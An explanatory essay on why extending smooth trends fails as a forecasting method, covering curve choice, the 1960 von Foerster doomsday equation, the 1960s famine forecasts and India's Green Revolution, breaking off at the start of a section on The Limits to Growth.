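# Why extending smooth trends fails as technology forecasting, and what to do instead

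## What is trend extrapolation, and what does it assume?

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and continuing the curve into the future. The quantity may be a population, the price of petrol or the number of transistors on a chip. In its pure form, the method uses only the past data of the series itself, and Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, confined the word "extrapolation" to such methods. A later handbook chapter, Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, states the working assumption that the variable will keep behaving as it has so far.

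Trend extrapolation is appealing largely because it requires little from the forecaster. A forecaster can extend a trend line for chips without a theory of why they improve, and anyone with the same data can check the result. But unlike a theory of why the quantity grows, a fitted curve gives no hint of when the growth might stop.

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates modern technology forecasting to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed the technology of the Second World War for the US Army Air Forces. That survey relied on expert judgement, as did the Delphi method of the 1950s and 1960s, in which RAND, a research organisation set up to help the Air Force, questioned experts anonymously over several rounds. Curve-fitting developed over the same period. Its textbook example became Moore's law, the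 observation that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubles about every two years, and *Technology forecasting*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, still uses it. *Technological Forecasting*, an overview in the journal *Management Science*, counted trend extrapolation among the "old standbys" even as newer techniques spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still lists it, beside expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power, as a way to forecast when AI will do most economically valuable work as well as people do.

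### Projection and forecast

A projection shows what follows if a trend holds, whereas a forecast is what its author expects to happen. Demographers insist on this difference. IPP's *Population projections*, a definition from a French research institute, describes a projection as a calculation of the population that would result from a set of assumptions.

In April 2026, the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, showed how much a projection depends on its assumptions. Its previous projections had the UK population growing until 2096, while the new ones have it peaking at 72.5 million in 2054. The projected population for 2049 fell from 75.9 million to 72.4 million. The ONS mainly changed its assumptions, lowering assumed long-run net migration from 340,000 people a year to 230,000 and the average number of children per woman from 1.45 to 1.42. The revision doesn't make the older projection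 wrong as an if-then statement, because that projection assumed higher migration.

SMF, a British think tank, rejects this defence, calling the difference between a projection and a forecast "a distinction without difference". Its argument relies on etymology, which proves little, but the ONS's own practice supports the objection better. The ONS recommends its projections for estimating the future cost of state pensions, and pensions planners want to know what is likely. It also left three years of unusually high migration out of the ten-year average behind its assumption because it judged the remaining years more representative, which is already a judgement about what to expect. The distinction is logically sound, but anyone who builds a budget on a projection is using it as a forecast.

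### The four curves

To extend a trend, a forecaster must first choose a shape for it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) say in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* that the method's success depends on that choice. Most of what follows uses four shapes. In each formula, y is the quantity and t is time.

**Linear growth** adds the same amount every year: y = a + bt, where a is the starting value and b is the yearly addition. Even a linear trend can give badly wrong forecasts if extended far enough. Armstrong quotes Mark Twain, who noted that the Lower Mississippi had shortened by 242 miles in 176 years and concluded that in another 742 years it would be a mile and three-quarters long.

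In **exponential growth**, a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year: y = a·e^(kt), where a is the starting value, k is the growth rate, t is the time in years, and e is about 2.718. Its doubling time is ln 2 / k, or roughly 0.69 divided by the growth rate. This doesn't depend on the starting value, so going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

This is also why forecasters like logarithmic scales, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that 1 to 10 takes up as much of the axis as 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of both sides of the exponential formula gives ln y = ln a + kt, a straight line with slope k that can be extended with a ruler. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this method in its simplest form. It takes estimates by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, of the length of task that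 each of ten GPT models completes 80 per cent of the time. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these estimates by least squares and uses not quite seven years of data to project about five years ahead, to the end of 2030.

**Hyperbolic growth** follows y = C / (T − t), where C is a constant, t is time and T is a fixed date. The larger the quantity, the higher its percentage growth rate, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and y goes to infinity. On a logarithmic scale, the curve bends upwards. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this family to world population in 1960.

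**An S-curve** rises almost exponentially, then slows and levels off. The most common version is the logistic, y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The logistic reaches this point at exactly half its ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains the shape through the growth rate, k(1 − y/L)y. While y is small compared with L, the factor (1 − y/L) is close to 1 and growth is very nearly exponential. As y rises towards L, this factor shrinks towards zero and slows the growth.

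Forecasters do not use the four curves equally. Tsai and colleagues searched the literature from 1990 to 2022 and kept 25 studies that fitted curves to technologies and then tested them on data held back from the fit. Ten of these studies tried an S-shaped curve, but Tsai and colleagues list no hyperbola among the methods. Armstrong's evidence probably supports leaving it out. He reviewed eight studies of forecasts that extrapolated a trend's acceleration or deceleration as well as the trend itself. The extra term improved accuracy in one study and worsened it in five.

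### One series, four futures

Suppose that a port handles 100,000 containers in year 0, about 119,000 in year 5 and 140,000 in year 10. It is easy to draw all four curves exactly through the first and last of these readings. The S-curve has one more number to fix than the others, so for the moment give it a ceiling of 300,000. In thousands of containers:

| Curve | Formula | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
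|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 + 4t | 120 | 140 | 180 | 220 |
| Exponential | 100·e^(0.0336t) | 118 | 140 | 196 | 274 |
| Hyperbolic | 3,500 / (35 − t) | 117 | 140 | 233 | 700 |
| S-curve | 300 / (1 + e^(−0.056(t − 12.4))) | 119 | 140 | 181 | 218 |

The curves differ by less than 3 per cent throughout the ten observed years. A strike or a wet winter could move the port's traffic by more than that, so the record is not a good basis for choosing among them. Twenty years after the last reading, however, the hyperbola is more than three times as high as the straight line, and five years later it is infinite. The exponential, which doubles every 20.6 years, lies between the two.

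The straight line and the S-curve still nearly agree in year 30, but only because of the ceiling chosen for the S-curve. The line passes 300,000 in year 50 and keeps rising, while the S-curve never reaches that value.

The ceiling was a guess. S-curves with ceilings of 200,000 or a million containers would also pass through the first and last readings. These two curves differ by about 2 per cent in year 5, but by year 30 they give 185,000 and 259,000 containers, and in the long run one forecast is five times the other. Ten years of data barely help to show which ceiling is right, which matters to anyone deciding how much quay to build.

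Sandberg and colleagues show that collecting more early data would not always solve this problem. They construct S-curves that grow exponentially, without slowing at all, until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but little or none about the later slowdown.

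They also tested the easier case, in which the curve really is logistic and the forecaster knows it. They estimated the ceiling from five noisy readings taken before the inflection point of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, so knowing something about the process evidently helps. But these averages make the method look slightly better than it is, because the estimation began by assuming that all ceilings between 0 and 2 were equally likely. The average of that range is 1, so a forecaster with no data would have estimated the ceiling correctly.

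S-curves fitted to real data tend to underestimate the ceiling. They put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level, whatever that level is. One forecast that Sandberg and colleagues cite, published in July 2020, had Covid-19 peaking that October with about 14 million total infections; by the time they wrote, the count was at least ten times as high. They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow early. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, the estimate of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

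The same caution applies to an S-curve offered as the sober alternative to an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the AI measurements that METR extrapolates exponentially. The S-curve levels off in the near future, while METR's curve keeps rising. Such fits tend to produce a near-term plateau whether or not one is coming.

### The four assumptions

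If the past data don't determine which curve to use, the forecaster needs some other basis for choosing one. Extending any curve past the last data point requires four assumptions. A forecaster has to believe them, while someone making a projection can list them as conditions.

The first assumption is that the driver, the process that produces the trend, will persist. For the port, the driver might be one factory that ships more every year. The forecast will be too high if the driver weakens and too low if it strengthens. The National Research Council gives this warning about all extrapolation methods. TFI, a forecasting consultancy, gives the example of online retail in the 1990s, when rapid growth in internet use led new businesses to expand quickly. The expected profits did not arrive, and the expansion sharply reversed.

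A forecaster also assumes that nothing new will replace the product on the chart. When something does, the forecast is too high for the old product and too low for what people will be able to do. Early forecasts for the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet were too low. The National Research Council blames a failure of imagination, because forecasters did not see that falling prices would combine with network effects, which make a network more valuable to each user as others join. A long, smooth trend for a whole industry can hide many such replacements, since it may be made up of successive S-curves, with each technology taking over as the previous one's curve flattens.

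Trend extrapolation also assumes that people who see the trend do not respond to it. If they act to stop the growth, the forecast will be too high, and if they rush to join in, it will be too low. These responses make forecasts hard to score afterwards. Sandberg and colleagues describe a gloomy epidemic forecast that frightens people into keeping their distance, which makes the epidemic smaller than predicted. They count that forecast as a success, which seems right, even though a table of errors would record it as a miss.

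Finally, extrapolation assumes that the measure keeps its meaning. A forecast will be too high if the measure rises while the thing it represents does not, and too low if the measure stops registering real growth. American petrol prices rose steeply from 1962 to 1981, but Armstrong adjusted them for inflation and found that it accounted for most of the rise, apart from a jump in the last three years. Anyone who extended the original line to forecast the price of petrol relative to other goods would mostly have been projecting inflation.

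Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI systems, can understate or overstate progress. Sarma and colleagues report that systems often reach the top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the tests' release, after which scores cannot rise even if the systems improve. They also report evidence that test material has ended up in the systems' training data, which raises scores without a matching gain in ability.

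Even a trend's direction can depend on how it is measured. Armstrong notes that researchers find the number of poor Americans rising when they define poverty by income and falling when they define it by consumption.

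## Why did the population forecasts of the 1960s fail?

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published a formula under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The formula came from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Later in the decade, two American books, *Famine 1975!* (1967) and *The Population Bomb* (1968), predicted that famines would come and that nobody could now prevent them.

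These forecasts failed for different reasons. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended a growth rate that was about to start falling, but their formula still tracked world population for about thirty years. The two books were roughly right about population over the years that mattered to their forecasts, but badly wrong about food.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot started from the standard equation for a growing population, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people, t is time in years and a is the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists often assume that the growth rate falls as N rises, because fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food and space. The population then follows an S-curve.

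People, the three argued, are unlike flies because they can communicate. In a larger population, more people can work together against hunger and disease, so the growth rate might rise with numbers instead of falling. They wrote this as a = a₀·N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. The rest is algebra:

1. Put the rising rate into the first equation: dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k).
2. Divide both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrate up to t₀, the date at which N becomes infinite: k·N^(−1/k) = a₀·(t₀ − t).
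3. Solve for N: N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k.

With k equal to 1, this is the simple hyperbola, y = C / (T − t).

The three then collected 24 estimates of world population, for dates from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula to them by least squares. They obtained K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent, which is small for data that reach back to the Roman Empire.

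Under this formula, the growth rate at any moment is k / (t₀ − t), and the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k))·(t₀ − t). For k = 0.99, the doubling time is almost exactly half the time left before t₀. Population would double in about 34 years from 1960, in five and a half years from 2016, and in a little over five months from the end of 2025.

The choice of day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fine print gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Even that range was too narrow, because it measures how far the data scatter around this particular curve and assumes the curve is the right one. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, suggests trying k = 1.17 with a doomsday around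 2100, which also fits reasonably well, at least by eye.

Von Foerster and his students also described their extrapolation as short, only 4 per cent beyond the last observation, but that percentage counts from the year 0. The extrapolation covered nearly seventy years, during which the population had to grow from under 3 billion to infinity. For fun, they also ran the equation that gave the 2026 date backwards, and calculated that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

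### Thirty years ahead of schedule

Demographers criticized the forecast. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that it would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recalls. Dorn's own forecast did worse than the one he mocked. For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula gave.

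The table compares the formula's value on 1 January of each year with the population recorded for that year, both in billions. Keyfitz (1977) described the population as just passing 4 billion in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*. The 1990 figure is a UN figure cited by Cohen (1992) in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*, and the next two come from Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994) and Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997). The others are current UN estimates.

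| Year | Formula | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1977 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

*Science* published at least two more articles on the subject, which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The figures support Umpleby's title. At the start of 1987 the world had about 5 billion people, while the formula gave 4.7 billion. The gap was wider in 1975, when the population was 4.1 billion and the formula gave 3.6 billion.

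Accounts differ slightly on when the world's population fell behind the formula's prediction. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that population was still ahead at the halfway mark in 1994, while the historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says that it began to fall behind around 1993. The actual and predicted populations were both near 5.6 billion, so rounding could explain the disagreement.

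The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper in *Science* in October 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he found that the hyperbola, despite its absurd endpoint, beat conventional demographic projections, which kept coming out too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Anyone who judged the two methods by their record in 1980 would therefore have picked the hyperbola, which was the wrong choice for the next forty years.

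Comparing growth rates was a better test, and it showed the formula's failure much earlier. The world's growth rate peaked in the 1960s, with estimates ranging from 2.09 per cent in 1968 to about 2.3 per cent in 1963, the latter from IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The higher figure probably reflects China's recovery from the famine of 1959–61, which averaging over several years would smooth out. The formula's growth rate was lower at the time, about 1.5 per cent in 1960, which is why the actual population pulled ahead. But the formula's rate keeps rising. It passed 2.09 per cent in 1979, when actual growth had been slowing for about a decade.

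From then on, the formula's figure grew faster than the actual population, but it took until about 1993 to catch up because population had gained a lead earlier. The break in the trend therefore showed in growth rates long before it showed in totals. In 1987, the total was still on schedule for doomsday, although the world's population was growing at less than 2 per cent a year and the formula required 2.5 per cent.

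After 1993, the gap between the formula and the actual population grew quickly. By the middle of 2024, the formula gave about 76 billion people, against the UN's estimate of 8.2 billion. On 13 November 2026, the population was about 8.3 billion, according to a figure published a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). A forecast of plain exponential growth would also have been too high, though by less. Keyfitz noted in 1977 that at the rate of increase at the time, the world would have about 15 billion people by 2050. The UN now projects fewer than 10 billion for that year.

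### Did von Foerster mean it?

According to the paper's subtitle, the population becomes infinite only if it keeps growing as it had over the previous two thousand years, so the result is what demographers call a projection. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot drew this distinction in a 1962 reply in *Science*, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". They also did not want that growth to continue, and the original paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for human numbers, which would bring the average family down to slightly more than two children.

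Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects to treating von Foerster's paper as a failed forecast. On his reading, von Foerster wrote it tongue in cheek and expected social or biological limits to keep population within bounds. Von Foerster's biography makes this plausible. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in his replies to critics. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print, he wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke.

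Rocha is probably right about the man, but readers took the equation at face value, as they did the official projections that pension planners use. MacEachern found it in textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography, usually presented without irony. In 1963, a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason to use pesticides. People used the equation as a forecast for thirty years, so it's fair to ask why it failed.

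### Why births fell

The formula includes only the difference between births and deaths, not separate figures for each. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, explains in news.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* that this difference had grown mainly because fewer people were dying, above all fewer children. The difference could not keep growing, because once most children survive, there are few child deaths left to prevent, and women can only bear so many children.

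In the early 1960s, there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, so the population would have grown by roughly 3.5 per cent a year even if nobody had died. The formula's growth rate passes that level in about 1998, and after that date the forecast would have required higher birth rates than those of 1960 even with no deaths. Critics at the time objected instead that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. They were right, but the formula's doubling time doesn't drop below nine months until 2025, a quarter of a century after the limit on births would have stopped the curve.

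The world never tested that limit, because birth rates fell. The fall was part of what demographers call the demographic transition. Before the transition, people have many children but many of those children die, so the population grows slowly. Then clean water, vaccines and steadier food supplies lower the death rate, while couples keep having as many children as their parents did, so the population grows very fast for a few decades.

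After a delay that varies from country to country, births fall too. Parents who expect their children to live no longer need to have extra children in case some die. When families move to cities and send their children to school, each child costs more and earns less. Women who stay in education tend to marry later, and contraception lets couples stop when they have as many children as they want. Growth then slows, and in some countries the population shrinks. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman has dropped from about five in the mid-1960s to a little over two. In Bangladesh, it fell from nearly seven in the early 1970s to a little over two within about forty years.

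Cohen says von Foerster's mistake was not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. Cohen is more forgiving in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a report on the Slovenian news site 24ur, where he says that the picture was correct until about that time and that nobody could have known in 1960 that growth was about to peak. That seems a little generous. Nobody could have known the date of the peak, but the shift to smaller families was already visible in individual countries. Japan's birth rate had halved between 1947 and 1957, and Western Europe had gone through most of the transition before the Second World War.

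Von Foerster and his students could not see any of this in their data, which consisted of 24 totals for world population. They argued that world totals remove the effect of migration and local fluctuations, but the totals also hid the countries that already showed what would later happen elsewhere.

Other people did look at those countries. In *The Numbers Game*, a chapter from the early 1970s, the science editor John Maddox accepted that the pace of growth at the time couldn't continue indefinitely, but he already saw signs that social forces would hold back the fastest-growing populations within a few decades. World population was still above the doomsday formula's prediction when he wrote.

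Few people noticed the change, partly because the total kept climbing. Moffett explains that the growth rate peaked and dropped, but poor countries had so many young people that births stayed high even as each woman had fewer children. Demographers call this population momentum. It explains how the formula could still seem accurate in 1987, when the growth rate had been falling for nearly twenty years.

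The curve also fit a shorter period of history than it seemed to. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the record with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found very slow exponential growth at first, then a gradual speeding up, and only from about 1700 a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030. Ediev finds good agreement only between 1600 and the middle of the twentieth century. On either dating, von Foerster's law had held for a few centuries of falling death rates rather than for two thousand years. Birchenall makes a similar point with an imaginary forecaster in 200 BCE who extends the growth of the Neolithic, when people took up farming, and so expects the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

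### The famine forecasts

Most people who worried about population in the 1960s were thinking about food, not hyperbolic growth curves. William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, argued in *Famine 1975!* that poor countries had exploding populations and static agriculture. They predicted that by 1975 several of these countries would be in a serious food crisis and too poor to buy grain. Even if American farmers planted every available field, they would not be able to grow enough for everyone.

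The Paddocks therefore recommended triage, the method army doctors use to decide whom to treat. They wanted the United States to sort hungry countries into those that would survive without help, those that help could save, and those beyond saving. They put India and Egypt in the last group, which would get no food.

*The Population Bomb* followed a year later and sold more than two million copies. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, wrote it with his wife Anne. It opens, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." The Ehrlichs predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. They could not see how India might feed 200 million more people by 1980. Paul Ehrlich wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected India to be self-sufficient in food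 by 1971.

The forecasters assumed that population would keep growing on trend while food production leveled off. World population had grown from 2 billion around 1930 to nearly 4 billion within about a generation, and it was on course to double again. They believed food production was close to its limits.

These were unusually clear forecasts, with numbers and dates, and it is possible to score them:

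| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people starve (the Ehrlichs) | 1970s; in later editions, 1970s and 1980s | Several million famine deaths over the two decades |
| The world death rate rises substantially (the Ehrlichs) | None stated | It fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90 |
| India cannot feed 200 million more people (the Ehrlichs) | 1980 | India had over 150 million more people by 1980, passed 200 million soon after, and had no mass famine |
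| India is not self-sufficient in food (the Ehrlichs) | 1971 | Net grain imports fell from about 10 million tonnes in 1966 to 2 million in 1971, and to nothing in 1972 |
| Food crises strike several poor countries (the Paddocks) | 1975 | Famines in Ethiopia and Bangladesh, but none in India or Egypt |

The Paddocks' forecast was closer to what happened than the Ehrlichs'. There was a world food crisis between 1972 and 1974, when bad harvests and huge Soviet purchases sharply raised the price of wheat. India's grain imports climbed back above 7 million tonnes in 1975, the year in the Paddocks' title. Someone judging the book then might have called it half right. But by 1977 India was importing almost no grain, and the countries the Paddocks had wanted to abandon were feeding more people than before.

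Food per person is the fairest single test of the Ehrlichs' argument, because they claimed that population would outrun the food supply. According to the FAO, the UN's food agency, the world's average supply rose from about 2,360 calories per person per day in the mid-1960s to 2,440 in the mid-1970s and 2,800 in the late 1990s. In South Asia, the region the Ehrlichs worried about most, it fell from about 2,020 to 1,990 in the first of those decades, then rose to 2,400 by the late 1990s. Their fear for the region was reasonable, but supply fell by only one or two per cent, far less than the collapse they described.

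The famines that did occur didn't fit the forecasters' theory either. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had cost farm labourers their work, and speculation had raised the price of rice beyond what they could pay. Sen also observed that democracies with a free press have almost never had a major famine, because their governments are under pressure to respond. War and politics explain mass starvation since the 1960s much better than the ratio of people to food does.

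The population side of the forecast, by contrast, held up well. The growth rate of the late 1960s implied that the population would double in about 33 years, and it actually took a little over forty. Birth rates were falling, but population momentum meant that this made little difference to the number of people to feed in 1975 or 1980. The demographic transition prevented the outcome von Foerster forecast, but it came much too late to prevent the famine the Ehrlichs forecast for India, which must have been averted by something else.

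### How India fed itself

The Green Revolution was the rapid spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s. Farmers can raise yields by adding nitrogen fertiliser, but traditional wheat then grows so tall and heavy with grain that it falls over. In Mexico, a team under the American agronomist Norman Borlaug crossed local wheat with short varieties descended from a Japanese dwarf wheat. The new plants had short, stiff stems, so they stayed upright under heavy fertiliser, and they put more of their growth into grain. Borlaug had also bred them to resist rust, a fungal disease, and to ripen regardless of day length, so they grew well far from Mexico.

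The new seeds needed fertiliser to reach their potential and reliable water to make use of the fertiliser. In the Indian state of Punjab, farmers already had canals, and they drilled hundreds of thousands of wells. The new wheat ripened quickly, so many farmers could grow a second crop each year.

Indian policy mattered as much as the plants. After the monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, India depended on shipments of American food aid, which President Lyndon Johnson released a little at a time to press for farm reform. The agriculture minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, and the plant scientist M. S. Swaminathan pushed for the Mexican varieties despite considerable opposition, and in 1966 India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed. The government had also set up an agency to buy grain at guaranteed prices, so farmers who borrowed money for fertiliser could be fairly sure of selling their harvest.

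India harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965, before the droughts. It harvested more than 16 million in 1968 and nearly 24 million in 1971. The average yield rose from roughly 0.9 tonnes per hectare to 1.3 over the same six years, then doubled by the end of the century. The Ehrlichs dropped their remark about self-sufficiency from the 1971 edition of their book.

New seeds do not prevent famine on their own, because labourers without wages can't buy grain, however large the harvest. When drought struck the state of Maharashtra in 1972 and 1973, the authorities employed nearly five million people at the peak on roads and reservoirs, and paid them enough to buy food. India also distributed subsidised grain through public shops. People went hungry and some died, but there was no famine on the scale of those under British rule.

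A forecaster could have seen signs that this was coming. Mexico had been growing the new wheat for years and had gone from importing wheat to exporting it. India's seed order was public knowledge two years before *The Population Bomb* was published, and India had a record harvest in 1968, the same spring the book came out. But nobody could be sure that varieties bred in Mexico would succeed on millions of small Indian farms, and a forecaster who counted on it in 1965 would have been gambling. The Ehrlichs were wrong to treat failure as certain. They wrote that food production should be increased, at least temporarily, but didn't believe it could rise fast enough.

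Naive extrapolation only partly explains why the famine forecasts failed. Food production had been growing along with population for decades, and a forecaster who extended both trends would have predicted roughly what happened. The Ehrlichs and the Paddocks went wrong because they expected the growth in food production to stop, and were so confident that they gave dates.

### The Ehrlichs' defence

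The Ehrlichs never gave up the book's main argument. In a 2009 retrospective, they wrote that perhaps its most serious flaw was that it had been "much too optimistic about the future". In 2015, Paul Ehrlich said his language would be even more apocalyptic if he were writing the book then. The journalist Dan Gardner, who interviewed him at length, could get him to admit only one outright mistake, failing to foresee the destruction of the rainforests. Ehrlich died in March 2026, but the dispute over his record continued. Late that year PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a tribute to him.

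The Ehrlichs and their supporters have argued, among other defences, that the book's predictions were only illustrations. That is true of its stories about possible futures, but not of the opening page, where the Ehrlichs stated that hundreds of millions would die in spite of any crash programme. That forecast was unconditional, unlike von Foerster's, which included an "if".

Paul Ehrlich also tried to show that the number was not so far off. In 2009 he suggested that between 200 and 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That is 50 to 75 million per decade, while he had predicted hundreds of millions for the 1970s alone. Even that total can be reached only by counting people who died of disease after chronic undernourishment had weakened them. Those deaths were terrible, but they were also common before 1968, and the Ehrlichs had predicted that the death rate would rise, when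 in fact it fell.

A more interesting defence is that the warnings worked because they frightened people into acting. Forecasts can certainly defeat themselves in this way, as when a gloomy epidemic forecast keeps people at home. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a conference in Vienna, held on the date of von Foerster's doomsday, where researchers were still debating whether predictions of catastrophe help to prevent it or make matters worse.

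The dates do not support this defence of *The Population Bomb*. India ordered its Mexican wheat in 1966, and the Rockefeller Foundation had been paying for the research since the 1940s. India had started a national family planning programme in 1952. World population growth peaked either in the year the book appeared or five years earlier. The defence also contradicts the text. The Ehrlichs had said that no programme could avert the famines, so if a programme did avert them, the Ehrlichs were wrong about the claim they were most certain of.

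The defence is stronger for the whole campaign, of which the book was a late part. Campaigners had been circulating a pamphlet with almost the same title since 1954, and by the late 1960s governments and foundations were spending heavily on contraception in poor countries. Some of that spending lowered fertility. In the Matlab area of Bangladesh, health workers began bringing contraceptives to women's homes in about half of the villages in 1977, and fertility there settled about 15 per cent below that in the other half. But fertility also fell steeply in the villages without the programme. Alarm about population may have sped up the decline a little, but it doesn't explain most of it.

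The Ehrlichs' last defence is that the consequences they warned of are still to come. The Green Revolution has done real harm. Farmers in Punjab have pumped water out of the ground much faster than rain replaces it, fertiliser has polluted rivers and wells, and a larger and richer population has done great damage to the climate and to other species. The number of undernourished people has not fallen much either. The undernourished share of the population in developing countries halved from 33 to 16 per cent between about 1970 and 2010, but the UN still counted 925 million undernourished people in 2010.

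These are serious problems, and the Ehrlichs deserve some credit for drawing attention to the environmental ones early. But they don't vindicate the forecast, which was of mass starvation in a particular decade. If a predicted catastrophe has no date, no observation can count against it, because it could always still be coming. Paul Ehrlich seems to have understood the value of dates himself, since he bet the economist Julian Simon on what metal prices would be by a set date.

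### What the alarm justified

Near the end of *The Population Bomb*, the Ehrlichs considered that they might be wrong and concluded that it didn't much matter, since their proposals would benefit humanity anyway. This common argument for acting on uncertain warnings is a good one when the action is cheap and harmless, but some of the Ehrlichs' proposals were neither.

They proposed taxes on families that would rise with each additional child. They discussed adding temporary sterilants to water or staple foods, but set the idea aside because the necessary research did not exist. Paul Ehrlich supported compulsory sterilisation for Indian men with three or more children. The book also endorsed the Paddocks' triage, including an end to food aid for India. Von Foerster and his students had been much vaguer. They mentioned heavier taxes on families with more than two children, and MacEachern points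 out that their paper does not make clear whether the "peoplo-stat" meant contraception or compulsion.

Governments did turn to compulsion. During the state of emergency that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared in 1975, Indian officials worked to sterilisation quotas. They withheld salaries, licences and ration cards from people who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about 8 million people in the year 1976–77. China introduced its one-child policy a few years later and enforced it with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations until 2015.

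The Indian and Chinese governments had their own reasons for population control and their own advocates of it, and Chinese planners drew on their own mathematical projections, so it would be wrong to blame one American book for what they did. But the alarm of the 1960s did make such measures respectable abroad. Foreign governments and lenders had spent a decade urging India to lower its birth rate, and few of them objected when it used force.

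The coercion also achieved less than its defenders claimed. Indians voted Gandhi out in 1977, partly over the sterilisations, and the family planning programme took years to regain their trust. In China, fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman to under three in the decade before the one-child policy, though under a campaign that also used heavy pressure. The Indian state of Kerala, which had good schools for girls and good basic health care, reached similarly low fertility by the late 1980s without compulsion.

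In 1966, before the first large harvest of the new wheat, American grain was feeding tens of millions of Indians. If Washington had followed the Paddocks' advice of triage and stopped sending food to India, the famine they predicted might well have happened, and their forecast would have looked correct.

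## Was The Limits to Growth wrong, and was it an extrapolation?

The Ehrlichs expected famine because they believed food production was close to its limits. Four years later, in *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) used a computer simulation to study how growth in population and industry might end on a planet of fixed size. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a project for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. Their book sold more than 10 million copies in 30 languages, according to MacNeil (2025) in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*.

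The main conclusion of The Limits to Growth, published in 1972, was that if existing trends continued, growth would stop within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline of both population and industry. Nobody can call that conclusion wrong before 2072, although some of the reasoning behind it now looks weak. The book did not predict that the world would run out of oil and several metals by the 1990s, though many people remember it that way.

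### How World3 works

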